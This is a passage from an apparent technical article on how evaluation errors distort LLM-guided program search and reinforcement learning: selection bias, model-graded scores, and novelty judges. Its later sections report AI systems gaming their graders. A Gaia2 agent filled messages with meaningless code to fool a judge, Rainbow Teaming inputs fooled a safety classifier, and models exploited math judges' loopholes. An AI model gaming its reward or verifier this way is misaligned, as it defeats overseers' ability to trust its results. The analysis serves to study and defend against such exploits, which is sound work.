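To derive this, let b = σ_e² / (σ_v² + σ_e²). The covariance of e − bu with u is σ_e² − b(σ_v² + σ_e²), which is zero. Because e − bu and u are both weighted sums of the same independent normal variables, zero covariance makes them independent. The expected value of e − bu is therefore zero whatever the value of u, so the expected value of e given u is bu.

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error has one of 4. Then b = 16/(9 + 16) = 0.64. A candidate that scores 10 points above average owes 6.4 of them to error, on average, and is really only 3.6 points better than a typical candidate. The gap grows with the size of the search:

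| Candidates tested | Typical lead of the top score | Part due to error | Part due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 8.8 |

In this model, the estimate exaggerates the winner's quality more in a larger search, but the search still finds better candidates. Independent errors therefore can't explain why IBM's search converged on codes with d = 2. In IBM's search, the errors depended on quality, because codes with high k tended to have both small distances and large overestimates.

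To allow for this, let c be the covariance between v and e. The expected true quality of a candidate with score u becomes:

E[v | u] = u·(σ_v² + c) / (σ_v² + σ_e² + 2c)

If c is below −σ_v², the numerator is negative, and a higher score means a worse candidate on average. With standard deviations of 3 for quality and 4 for error, this happens when their correlation is below −0.75. At −0.8, each extra point of score goes with about 0.1 points less quality. BP-OSD's errors can never be negative, so they aren't normally distributed and the formula can't predict IBM's figures. The formula does show that a higher score can mean a worse candidate on average only if the errors vary more than the true quality does.

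### When repeating the test helps

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces error that varies at random from run to run. With 16 independent runs, the error variance is divided by 16. In the example, that variance falls from 16 to 1, and the share of a high score due to error falls from 64% to 10%.

Systematic error recurs in every run, so averaging runs doesn't reduce it. Suppose 12 of the 16 units of error variance are systematic and only 4 are random. Averaging 16 runs then reduces the total to 12.25, and error still makes up 58% of a high score. More runs can't bring that share below 57%.

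BP-OSD has both kinds of error. More trials never make its estimate worse, because the system keeps the smallest harmful error found so far. For the gross code, all 30 batches of trials gave the correct distance of 12. For [360, 40, 2], ten times as many trials lowered the estimate from 24 to 6, which is still three times the true distance of 2. An estimate that stays the same with more trials can also be wrong. For one code with n = 360 and k = 40, raising the number of trials from 60,000 to 150,000 left the estimate at 20, although the true distance is at most 4.

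Changing the method can help when repeating it doesn't. On [288, 24, 12], the search's original decoder setting found no harmful error on fewer than 24 qubits in 50,000 trials, while another setting found one on 12. The original setting matched the lowest bound from any setting for 49 of the 154 representations, and the best setting did so for 100. But all of these settings use the same basic decoder, and they all failed on the worst codes.

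### The same problem with a trained filter

The selection formula is the same whether the error comes from a heuristic or a trained model. Schneider and Nachmani trained a neural network, BB-Net, on a dataset of about 58,000 quantum codes from the same families that IBM searched, and they propose using it to screen candidates in searches guided by machine learning. Its predictions matched the reference distance for 96.39% of test codes, compared with 94.86% for the best heuristics, which took up to 10,000 times as much computing time. On the test codes with certified exact distances, BB-Net was right 98.94% of the time.

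These are good results for a fast filter, but they don't show how accurate BB-Net would be on the codes that a search selects. If its 3.6% error rate held across 200,000 codes, about 7,200 predictions would be wrong, and the codes with the largest overestimates would rise to the top. The error rate could also be higher among selected codes, because a search can move into a region that the test set barely covers.

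Another concern is that most of the reference distances are upper bounds from long heuristic searches rather than proven values. If those searches overestimate the distances of a particular kind of code, BB-Net can learn to do the same, and a test against similar references would count its wrong predictions as correct. Running BB-Net again wouldn't help, since a trained network normally gives the same answer for the same input. A search that used BB-Net would still need exact distances for its leading codes.

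### Fast verifiers in Google's complexity-theory work

A search can use a fast test more safely if someone checks the test first. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to study problems such as MAX-4-CUT, which involves dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is intractable for large networks, so theorists try to prove how close to the best any efficient algorithm can get.

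Such proofs use gadgets, small networks that translate a problem already known to be hard into MAX-4-CUT. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem, but scoring one exactly means considering every way of dividing its points into four groups. The final gadget has 19 points, so there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide them.

Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve speed up the verifier, the program that scores the gadgets. They started from a brute-force version and rewarded new versions for solving larger test networks within an average of one second. The final verifier for MAX-4-CUT scored a 19-point gadget in about a second, 10,000 times as fast as brute force, which would therefore need nearly three hours. Much of the gain came from branch and bound, a method that skips whole groups of divisions once it can show that none beats the best found so far. Unlike random sampling, this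 method loses no accuracy if the program is correct.

The main danger was that AlphaEvolve would produce a verifier that was fast because it was wrong. The researchers tested each version on networks from 20 random models and also had a separate language model judge whether its code was correct. Each check was too lenient alone, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow to compute the right answers for the larger networks, so the researchers took them from earlier evolved verifiers that had passed the same checks. A mistake in one of those verifiers could therefore have spread to its successors.

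The theorems don't depend on any of this, because the researchers rechecked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that tests every constraint. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) also report that the original brute-force algorithm verified them, in *AI as a research partner*, a shorter account published by Google. The researchers used the best MAX-4-CUT gadget to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 98.7% of the best possible result, unless P = NP. The previous limit was 98.83%.

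IBM's researchers also checked their final codes with a slower, more reliable method, so the two projects differ mainly in what guided the search. Google's verifiers were meant to compute the true score, and people inspected them before accepting them. IBM's search used BP-OSD, which could only give an upper bound. Google's brute-force program, like any check at the end of a search, could not recover a better gadget that a fast verifier had scored too low.

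In another part of the work, Nagda and colleagues used a score that could underestimate a graph but never overestimate it. They wanted Ramanujan graphs in which some division of the points into two groups cuts as many links as possible. Finding the best division takes exponential time, so they had AlphaEvolve propose each graph together with one division, and scored the graph by the share of links that division cut. This share cannot exceed the share cut by the best division. For graphs with four links at each point, the search raised the best known share from 0.875 to 0.911.

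IBM's search maximised an upper bound on each code's distance, so every decoder failure raised a code's score. Scoring codes by a lower bound would have prevented this, and the exact solver provides one even when it stops early. However, a lower bound would underrate good codes whose proofs take a long time, so the search would lose some of them.

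## What does a language model's judgement add to the score?

A language model's grade lets a search favour qualities that no exact test measures, but a wrong grade can rank a worse program above a better one. How much damage a wrong grade does depends on how the evaluator combines it with the other scores.

### Qualities without an exact definition

Simplicity, readability, novelty and plausibility are hard to put into a formula. Readability depends on who reads the code and on whether its names and comments match what it does. Novelty depends on which differences count, since two routines can differ in every line and still use the same method. Plausibility often depends on knowledge that nobody thought to put into the evaluator. For example, an equation can fit every measurement and still predict a negative mass just outside the measured range.

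A language model can score a quality from a description in words alone. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shift from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities".

### Simplicity as a number

Some of these qualities have computable substitutes. For simplicity, the most obvious one is program length. Another is the size of the syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it reads code, with a node for each statement, operation, name and value. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so it rises with every branch. Here are all three measures for three lines of Python:

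| Code | Characters | Tree nodes | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price_after_tax = price * (1 + tax_rate)` | 40 | 7 | 1 |
| `x = y * (1 + z)` | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| `exec("x = y * (1 + z)")` | 23 | 4 | 1 |

All three lines do the same calculation. The second scores best on length because its names are short, although most people would find the first much easier to follow. The first two have the same node count because the count doesn't depend on what the names mean. The last line puts the calculation in a string and runs it as Python code. It is the hardest to read but has the fewest nodes, and a thousand-line program hidden in a string would still have only four. All three lines have the same cyclomatic complexity because none of them has a branch.

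Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve can shrink a file by up to 50% without worsening the program's performance, so a length score can be useful. It also warns that the language model will exploit a simple character count by deleting all the comments, and advises counting tree nodes or paths instead. This removes the reward for deleting comments but doesn't reward good ones.

A language model would probably rate the first of the three lines best, and for the right reason. But its grade can differ from what a particular reader finds simple. For a positive whole number n, the Python expression `n & (n - 1)` is zero exactly when n is a power of two. A model trained on many examples of this trick may grade it as simple, even though a colleague who has never seen it needs an explanation. The grade also has no fixed unit, so a new version of the model may grade the same program differently, even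 though the program's node count hasn't changed. A user who changes models during a search should therefore regrade the archive.

None of the systems in this section comes with a measurement of how well its model's grades for simplicity or readability match programmers' judgements. A user can run a small test by asking programmers to pick the simpler routine in each of a set of pairs and counting how often the model agrees. The two routines in each pair should be similar in length, because otherwise a character count might agree with the programmers just as often. Some pairs should come from late in a search, when selection has had time to favour code that the model overrates. The estimate would still be rough, since agreement on 80 of 100 pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

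### One wrong grade used in four ways

Suppose programs A and B both pass the exact check, with performance scores of 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B. Both deserve a simplicity grade of 0.40, so A is the better program. The model correctly gives A 0.40 but gives B 0.95, perhaps because B has tidy comments.

| Use of the grade | Result with B's wrong grade | Result if B were graded 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the total score | B wins, 0.860 to 0.850 | A wins, 0.850 to 0.805 |
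| Gate at 0.5 | only B survives | neither survives |
| Tie-breaker after performance | A wins | A wins |
| Keep every program that no other beats | both survive | only A survives |

In the last row, one program beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of programs that no other program beats.

**A weighted total** trades performance for simplicity at a fixed rate. If p is performance, m is the model's grade and w is the grade's weight, the total is:

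(1 − w)p + wm

Overrating a program by δ therefore raises its score as much as an extra wδ / (1 − w) of performance would. With a weight of 10%, B's excess of 0.55 adds as much to its score as about 0.061 of performance, which is more than A's lead of 0.05. B would win at any weight above one-twelfth (about 8.3%). The user can choose a weight by deciding how much performance to give up for simpler code. At 10%, raising the grade from 0 to 1 offsets a loss of about 0.11 in performance.

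The two scores also need comparable scales. Google Cloud recommends dividing each measure by its value for the starting program before applying weights, so that each starts at 1. Otherwise, a score with no upper limit can dominate one that runs from 0 to 1.

**A gate** at 0.5 correctly discards A if the user really needs code that simple, but it wrongly keeps B. Suppose a third program, C, has a performance of 0.80 and a deserved grade of 0.90. Of the three, only C meets the requirement, but B also passes the gate and outranks C.

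**A tie-breaker** gives the same result with either grade, because the model's grade can't outweigh a difference in performance. But finely measured scores almost never tie, so the grade may have no effect. A program with a performance of 0.9001 would beat a much simpler one with 0.9000.

Treating any difference below 0.01 as a tie fixes this but can make the ranking circular. For example, three programs might have performances of 0.900, 0.893 and 0.886, and simplicity grades of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The second ties with the first on performance and beats it on simplicity, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third, because their performances differ by 0.014. Sorting programs into fixed performance bands and comparing grades only within a band avoids this problem, although two programs with nearly equal performance can then fall into different bands.

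**The Pareto frontier** delays the choice, so A stays on it despite B's wrong grade. Google Cloud notes that AlphaEvolve's program database maintains such a frontier across all of a user's metrics. But C still drops out, because B has higher performance and a higher grade. If B were graded correctly, the frontier would contain A and C, the two programs the user would want to choose between. An overrated program can also stay on the frontier for a long time, since only a program with at least as high a grade can displace it.

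A tie-breaker with bands is the safest of the four when nobody has tested the grades. If the user is willing to give up some performance for simplicity, the frontier is usually better than a weighted total, because a person can read the few programs on it before choosing one.

### How OpenEvolve mixes in model feedback

The AlphaEvolve white paper describes model feedback but doesn't give a formula for it. OpenEvolve, the open-source reimplementation, can use separate language models to review each program. A proposed update to its developer guide describes two settings for these reviews. `use_llm_feedback` turns them on and is off by default. `llm_feedback_weight` sets their weight in the final score and defaults to 0.1.

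The code didn't follow the second setting when it calculated the combined score. A change proposed to OpenEvolve (2026) in February shows that the evaluator used fixed weights:

combined score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × average model grade

A user who relied on the documented default would therefore have given the model's feedback three times the intended weight. OpenEvolve's advanced configuration example turns on model feedback without setting a weight, so anyone who copied it while using that version would also have got a weight of 30%.

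In the invented example, B scores 0.880 and A scores 0.750 under the fixed weights. B's higher grade can now offset a performance deficit of about 0.24, instead of 0.061. A program with B's grade would beat A even if its performance were only 0.67.

The proposed change replaces 0.7 and 0.3 with 1 − w and w, where w is the user's setting. GitHub Copilot's automatic review flagged that nothing keeps w between 0 and 1. With w at 1.5, accuracy would have a weight of −0.5, so the search would favour less accurate programs. Users of the feature may want to check the formula in their installed version.

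The formula also treats the evaluator's own combined score as an accuracy, although that score could be on any scale. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the software's launch post, describes packing 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The sum rose from about 2.32 at generation 100 to 2.634 in the final solution. The post does not describe the run as using model grades. If a user added them with the 70/30 formula, this improvement would add about 0.22 to the score, slightly less than a rise of 0.74 in the simplicity grade would add.

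Evaluators don't have to return a combined score. If they don't, OpenEvolve averages all metrics except those that define the archive's grid, according to the developer guide. Each metric then has equal weight, so the score depends on the number of metrics as well as their values.

OpenEvolve can use simplicity without adding it to the score. Its MAP-Elites grid has a built-in feature called "complexity", which is the length of the code. Deleting comments moves a program to a different cell but doesn't raise its fitness. Users can also define features from their own metrics, which could include a model's grade. Using the grade as a feature would keep A and B in separate cells, but B could still take the cell that C should occupy.

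The reviews can also influence the search through their comments. OpenEvolve adds these comments, such as a suggestion to use better variable names, to the next prompt, along with error messages and timing data. Giving the reviews a low weight in the score doesn't reduce the comments' effect.

### Judging novelty before evaluation

In ShinkaEvolve, a language model judges whether a new program is different enough to be worth running. A separate model first turns the editable part of the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar code. The system compares this embedding with those of the other programs on the same island by calculating their cosine similarity:

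similarity(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards the program if it isn't.

The judge reviews only programs that the embedding test would have rejected as too similar to earlier ones. It can accept a program that changes one comparison from "less than" to "at most", which barely alters the text but may fix a bug. It can't reject a rewritten copy of an old method if the copy's similarity score is below the threshold, because the judge doesn't review those programs.

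*ShinkaEvolve* compares three versions of the system on the circle-packing task: one with no novelty filter, one that rejects every program with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and one that adds the language model judge to that filter. The embedding filter brought "substantial" gains, while the judge added only "marginal" ones. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't quantify the gains in the text. It concludes that embedding similarity is an effective substitute for a judgement of novelty.

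If few near-copies are valuable, that would explain the judge's small contribution. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals exceed the similarity threshold and only two of them are meaningfully different. The embedding filter saves 30 evaluations and loses two useful programs. A perfect judge would recover both, but it would need 30 model calls.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested the same kind of filter more widely. They built 12 search designs by combining four ways of prompting for edits with three ways of choosing parents. They ran all 12 on five tasks with no filter, with an embedding filter at 0.95 or 0.8, and with each of those filters plus a judge (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

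The table shows the average best score over the 12 designs for three of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher scores are better, so a salesperson's route of length 1,719 scores −1,719.

| Filter | Circle packing | Travelling salesperson | Job scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 ± 0.08 | −1,719 ± 16 | −91.94 ± 2.75 |
| Embedding, 0.95 | 2.19 ± 0.38 | −1,777 ± 29 | −95.79 ± 2.98 |
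| Embedding, 0.95, and judge | 2.33 ± 0.23 | −1,744 ± 46 | −95.93 ± 2.82 |
| Embedding, 0.8 | 2.34 ± 0.26 | −1,775 ± 17 | −91.68 ± 2.81 |
| Embedding, 0.8, and judge | 2.26 ± 0.30 | −1,735 ± 37 | −94.82 ± 2.75 |

The filters generally made the programs more varied, but they didn't consistently improve the best score. On the salesperson task, both embedding filters made the routes clearly longer, and adding the judge recovered more than half of the loss. Across all five tasks and both thresholds, adding the judge to the embedding filter raised the average in five comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Most of these differences are well within the confidence intervals.

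These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments measure progress against different resources. ShinkaEvolve rejects near-copies before running them, which saves evaluations, and its developers measure progress per evaluation. Sakarvadia and colleagues used the filters to keep near-copies out of the population and gave each search a fixed budget of tokens. Generating a program uses some of that budget even if the filter then rejects it. A novelty filter may therefore be worthwhile when each evaluation takes hours, but not when generating programs uses most of the compute.

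Sakarvadia and colleagues also suggest that variety helps some searches and harms others. A search that starts with poor programs may need to move away from them, while one that starts with good programs may do better by refining them. A novelty judge that only checks whether two programs differ can't distinguish these cases.

### When the model's grade is the whole score

Zhao and colleagues removed the computed score altogether. In their system, MADE, one language model divides the user's request into separate requirements, such as "the chart is a scatter plot" and "the chart has a title". Another model writes candidates. A judge then marks each requirement as met (1) or unmet (0) and comments on what is wrong. If vᵢ is the mark for requirement i and there are k requirements, the fitness is:

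(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

A candidate that meets five of eight requirements scores 0.625. The higher-scoring half of the candidates become parents, and the writing model revises them using the judge's comments. Zhao and colleagues used four candidates and three rounds of revision, with GPT-4.1 nano as the writer and GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the judge.

MADE was tested on four benchmarks: DevAI (software projects), InfoBench (instructions with many constraints), BigGen (questions that test abilities such as planning and reasoning) and MatPlotBench (charts that should match a reference image).

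| Measure | Comparison | Before | After | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | best of MADE's first candidates | 48.49% | 61.92% | not stated |
| DevAI, whole tasks solved | best of MADE's first candidates | 3.64% | 1.82% | not stated |
| InfoBench hard set, all constraints met | one answer from GPT-4.1 nano | 72% | 95% | not stated |
| BigGen, 1 to 5 | one answer from GPT-4.1 nano | 4.28 | 4.90 | judge |
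| MatPlotBench, 0 to 100 | one answer from GPT-4.1 mini | 46.20 | 59.85 | judge |

DevAI's requirements depend on one another, and the table counts a requirement as met only if those it depends on are also met. Zhao and colleagues emphasise MADE's lead over GPT-Pilot, an existing coding system. The evolutionary rounds account for about 13 of the 22 percentage points in that lead, because GPT-Pilot met 39.89% of the requirements and MADE's first candidates already met 48.49%.

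The share of whole tasks solved fell during those rounds, apparently from two of 55 to one, which is too small a change to show that evolution did harm. Still, the search met many more requirements without completing more projects. An average weights every requirement equally, so a project can score well while missing a part it needs to work.

Nothing in the paper independently confirms the gains, and it reports no ratings by people or by a different judging model. The judge gave the final scores on BigGen and MatPlotBench, so its mistakes could have affected both which candidate won and the winner's score. For DevAI and InfoBench, the paper doesn't state who or what decided whether requirements were met.

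Language models often give longer answers better scores, but padding doesn't explain the higher pass rate, because the average answer on InfoBench's hard set became slightly shorter, from 2,025 to 1,987 characters.

The comparisons with a single answer also favour MADE because it used more computing. On MatPlotBench, it cost about 17 times as much as the single answer, and some of the gain could have come from generating several charts and keeping the one the judge rated highest. An experiment without the judge's comments partly separates these effects. When the writer received only the numerical score, MADE scored 54.30, compared with 59.85 for the full system. The comments helped on this measure, although it again came from the judge.

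Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judge gives consistent scores. They had it rate the same charts ten times with its randomness turned up, and five times with noise or rescaling applied to the images. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated ratings of the same chart never differ. For single ratings, the correlation was 0.895 in the first test and 0.933 in the second. For averages of the repeated ratings, it was 0.988 and 0.986.

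The higher figures add no separate evidence. For a single-rating correlation r, the correlation for an average of n ratings follows from a standard formula:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 × 0.895 / (1 + 9 × 0.895) ≈ 0.988

The tests were also small, as the paper's statistics imply about 15 charts. More importantly, a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as it would be if it gave program B 0.95 every time.

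Splitting a request into requirements could also let an evaluator check some of them exactly, though Zhao and colleagues don't test this. For example, a program can read a chart's code or plotted objects to find out whether it has a title and whether it is a scatter plot. The evaluator could then use the model only for the remaining requirements, such as whether the labels are easy to read.

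## How does optimisation exploit model judges?

Optimisation exploits a model judge by producing more and more of the outputs that the judge wrongly approves. A judge that rarely errs on a fixed set of outputs can therefore end up approving mostly bad ones. Zhao and colleagues, whose system scored candidates entirely on the judge's marks, warned that evolution could produce candidates that merely suit the judge's biases.

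### Ordinary mistakes and exploitable ones

Suppose there are n types of bad output. Let wₖ be the share of bad outputs that belong to type k, and aₖ the share of that type that the judge approves. The judge's false-pass rate is:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A fixed test set measures this sum for one mix of types, but optimisation changes the mix, as it did with the inherited flaw in the earlier three-generation example. This can happen even when the judge looks accurate at first. Suppose 99% of bad outputs contain ordinary errors, which the judge approves 2% of the time, and the other 1% share a feature that makes the judge approve them 90% of the time. The false-pass rate is 2.9%. If the bad outputs in each generation descend only from approved bad outputs and keep their parents' type, 31% of bad outputs have the feature after one generation and 95% after two, and the false-pass rate rises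 to 30% and then 86%.

Random mistakes don't spread like this, because no feature of an output causes them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of scoring errors, mostly in reinforcement learning for language models. In this training, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the problems. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the scores were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model then solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training without that flaw.

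Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Random errors can still do serious damage. Another model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

A judge's average accuracy is at best a rough guide to how useful it will be in training. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a model-based checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also depends on which model produced the outputs being judged. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one, even though neither generator had trained against the checker.

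### What Gaia2's verifier checks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,120 tasks for AI agents in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Each task has a reference list of write actions (those that change something, such as sending a message). The verifier compares the agent's write actions with this list and ignores actions that only read information, because an agent can find the same fact in many ways.

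The verifier first checks that the agent used the same write tools the same number of times as the reference. It then tries to match each reference action to one of the agent's. Hard checks compare fields that must match exactly, such as the identifier of the email the agent answers. Fixed rules also check the order of dependent actions and, where a task sets a delay, their timing.

Free text, such as the body of an email, goes to a soft check. A language model receives the task, the reference text and the agent's text, and judges whether the two texts are equivalent. The agent succeeds only if every reference action has a match, so it must pass both the hard and soft checks.

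Froger and colleagues tested this design on 450 records of agents' actions that people had labelled as successes or failures. They compared it with a single judge that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Verifier | Agreement with the labels | Share of approvals that were right | Share of successes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72% | 53% | 83% |
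| Hard and soft checks | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Nearly half of the single judge's approvals were wrong, compared with one in a hundred for the combined verifier. But the records came from benchmark runs by agents based on various models, not from training an agent to satisfy the verifier.

### How an agent got past the soft check

When Froger and colleagues used an initial version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit it on Search tasks. These tasks ask questions such as which city most of the user's friends live in, and the only write action is sending a message with the answer. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to approve them wrongly. The paper's example message contains no meaningful information, and the judge approved it even though the reference answer was in the judge's prompt.

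The hard checks had no way to reject such a message:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same tools, used the same number of times | passes, because the agent sent one message |
| Exact fields | nothing to compare, because the answer is free text |
| Order of actions | passes, because there is only one action |
| Timing | nothing to compare if the task sets no delay |
| Model's comparison of the texts | passes wrongly |

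More accurate hard checks would not have helped, because none of them covered the field that contained the exploit. In a task that also required a reply to the right email at the right time, fooling the judge would have met only some of the requirements, which probably explains why the exploit appeared in Search tasks.

Another hard check could have caught this failure. For example, the verifier could require the message to include the city's name, although this would reject a correct answer that gave the name in another language. Froger and colleagues instead added a second soft check, which assesses the style of the text in the same way for every task. They report that this check stopped the failure and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no figures.

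The style check helped because text that fooled the judge about meaning did not also pass as normal writing. Longer training might still produce text that passes both checks.

### What changes in evolutionary search

The Gaia2 agent learned its exploit through reinforcement learning, which changes the model, so an exploit rewarded on some tasks can also appear in the model's answers to others. Removing it may require more training or a return to an earlier version. A search like AlphaEvolve's leaves the language model unchanged, and the exploit exists only in the archive and in prompts that include archived programs. A user who discovers it can repair the judge, rescore the archive and delete the programs that no longer pass.

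An archive is more vulnerable than reinforcement learning in another respect, because one wrong approval may be enough to let a bad program in. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns an exploit only if the exploit earns rewards repeatedly. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. But if an evolutionary search grades each program once and stores the result, a bad program with a 50% chance of approval can become a parent after a single wrong grade.

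*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows that simple selection, without any training, can exploit a model judge. The search covered four small Python tasks. In each of 12 rounds, a language model wrote eight programs, and the two highest-scoring programs became the basis for the next round. Half of each program's score was its pass rate on visible tests, and the other half was a grade from Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct but did not affect the search.

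One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs passed every visible test and scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged some intervals that did not touch. The judge's explanation listed the faulty line as a reason for full marks. An ordinary programming error matched a misunderstanding in the judge, so no strange text was needed.

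On a second task, parsing written durations, 37 programs in one run and 41 in the other scored well but failed the hidden tests, although both runs ended with correct programs. The other two tasks showed no gap between scores and hidden test results because the model wrote correct code from the first round. Four small tasks can't show how common the problem is, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Even so, the experiment is closer to evolutionary program search than Gaia2 is.

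### Does comparing two outputs help?

Rainbow Teaming searches for inputs that make a language model respond unsafely, so that the model's developers can find its weaknesses. It uses a MAP-Elites archive to keep the inputs varied. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes Mikayel Samvelyan, a Rainbow Teaming developer, on a problem with the first version.

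That version scored each input with a reward model, a classifier that estimated the probability that the target model's response was unsafe. The search began to favour inputs that fooled both the target model and the classifier. The classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, so the archive filled with inputs that didn't produce unsafe responses. According to Samvelyan, this happened because the inputs had become very unlike anything either model had learned to handle. The developers switched to a judge that compares two outputs, which he says was more resistant to this kind of reward hacking.

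*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) supports this with an experiment comparing both versions. The score-based search did better than the comparison-based search when judged by Llama Guard, the classifier whose score it was optimising, but worse when judged by GPT-4. We would expect this pattern if the score-based search had exploited Llama Guard. The published system still uses Llama Guard's score to help choose which kinds of input to try next, but no longer uses it to decide what enters the archive.

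The developers replaced a classifier with a different kind of judge, so the improvement could come from the new judge rather than from the switch to comparison. GPT-4 is also a model judge, and it may share some errors with the comparison judge.

Asking a judge to compare outputs also does not necessarily remove its errors. Suppose a bad output deserves 0.2 but the judge would give it 0.9, while a good output would correctly get 0.8. If the judge's comparisons follow those scores, the judge still picks the bad output. Comparison helps only if seeing both outputs together changes the judgement.

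Comparison has one clear advantage over scoring because it has no maximum score. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), Samvelyan's thesis, notes that the score-based search stopped updating its archive once the score reached its ceiling. A judge that compares candidates can still choose a new one over one that would already have had the top score. The search can then continue, although the judge's choice may be wrong.

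### Predicting the first exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether it is possible to predict, before training, which flaw in a judge a model will exploit first. The seven judges were language models that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer. They ranged in size from xVerify, with half a billion parameters, to a Qwen model with 35 billion.

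Each judge received 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness and text made to look like instructions to the judge. xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, while several other judges accepted some kinds on more than half.

A flaw matters in training only if the model produces the answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combined the judge's acceptance rate with the model's own behaviour in a measure they call exposure:

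exposure = N × p × a

Exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of answers the model writes per training step (256 in these experiments), p is the share of answers that are of a given kind, and a is the share of that kind that the judge accepts. If 4% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about 6.1 wrongly rewarded answers per step. If a second kind makes up 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 2.3. The model should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer of the second kind.

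The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 samples belonged to any of the 14 kinds. Before most runs, the researchers therefore trained it on examples that included each kind in a known proportion, from 0.3% to 4%. No exploitation appeared in the three control runs, which omitted these examples.

The model began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. Predicting that kind from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in six of those runs, and from the model's frequency alone in two.

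The researchers also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In six of these, they introduced only two kinds of worthless answer, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four, a fixed rule blocked one kind of answer, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in three. Where the rule blocked the kind that the model had exploited in the matching main run, it delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300, and the model then exploited another kind.

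The model exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. That judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Developers had built it from a judge that was 93.3% accurate, which the model exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted some worthless answers far more often than the original did.

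All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with the others in a group of eight, so a reward has more influence when few answers in the group get one. If q is the share that the judge accepts, the weight of each accepted answer is:

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A false approval therefore changes the model more when correct answers are rare. Evolutionary search has a similar weakness, because an overrated program stands out most when no other candidate scores well.

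The results cover one small model and 14 known kinds of answer, most of which the researchers had added themselves. Exposure can't reveal a flaw that nobody has thought to test for. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs another kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it.

For an archive, the expected number of wrong approvals over the whole search may matter more than the number per step. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a search of 2,000 candidates would have about a 20% chance of producing at least one worthless answer of these kinds. That rate was much too low to start exploitation in the training runs, but one wrong approval could be enough to start it in an archive that stores scores.

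### Which defences work?

**Narrower questions** give a judge less to get wrong. Gaia2's verifier checks one text field at a time, and 99% of its approvals were right, compared with 53% for the single judge. Some of that gain comes from the hard checks rather than the narrower questions. Requiring a pass or fail verdict was not enough to prevent exploitation in Gozel's experiment, where the evaluator gave the final programs full marks even though they passed 83% of the hidden tests on average.

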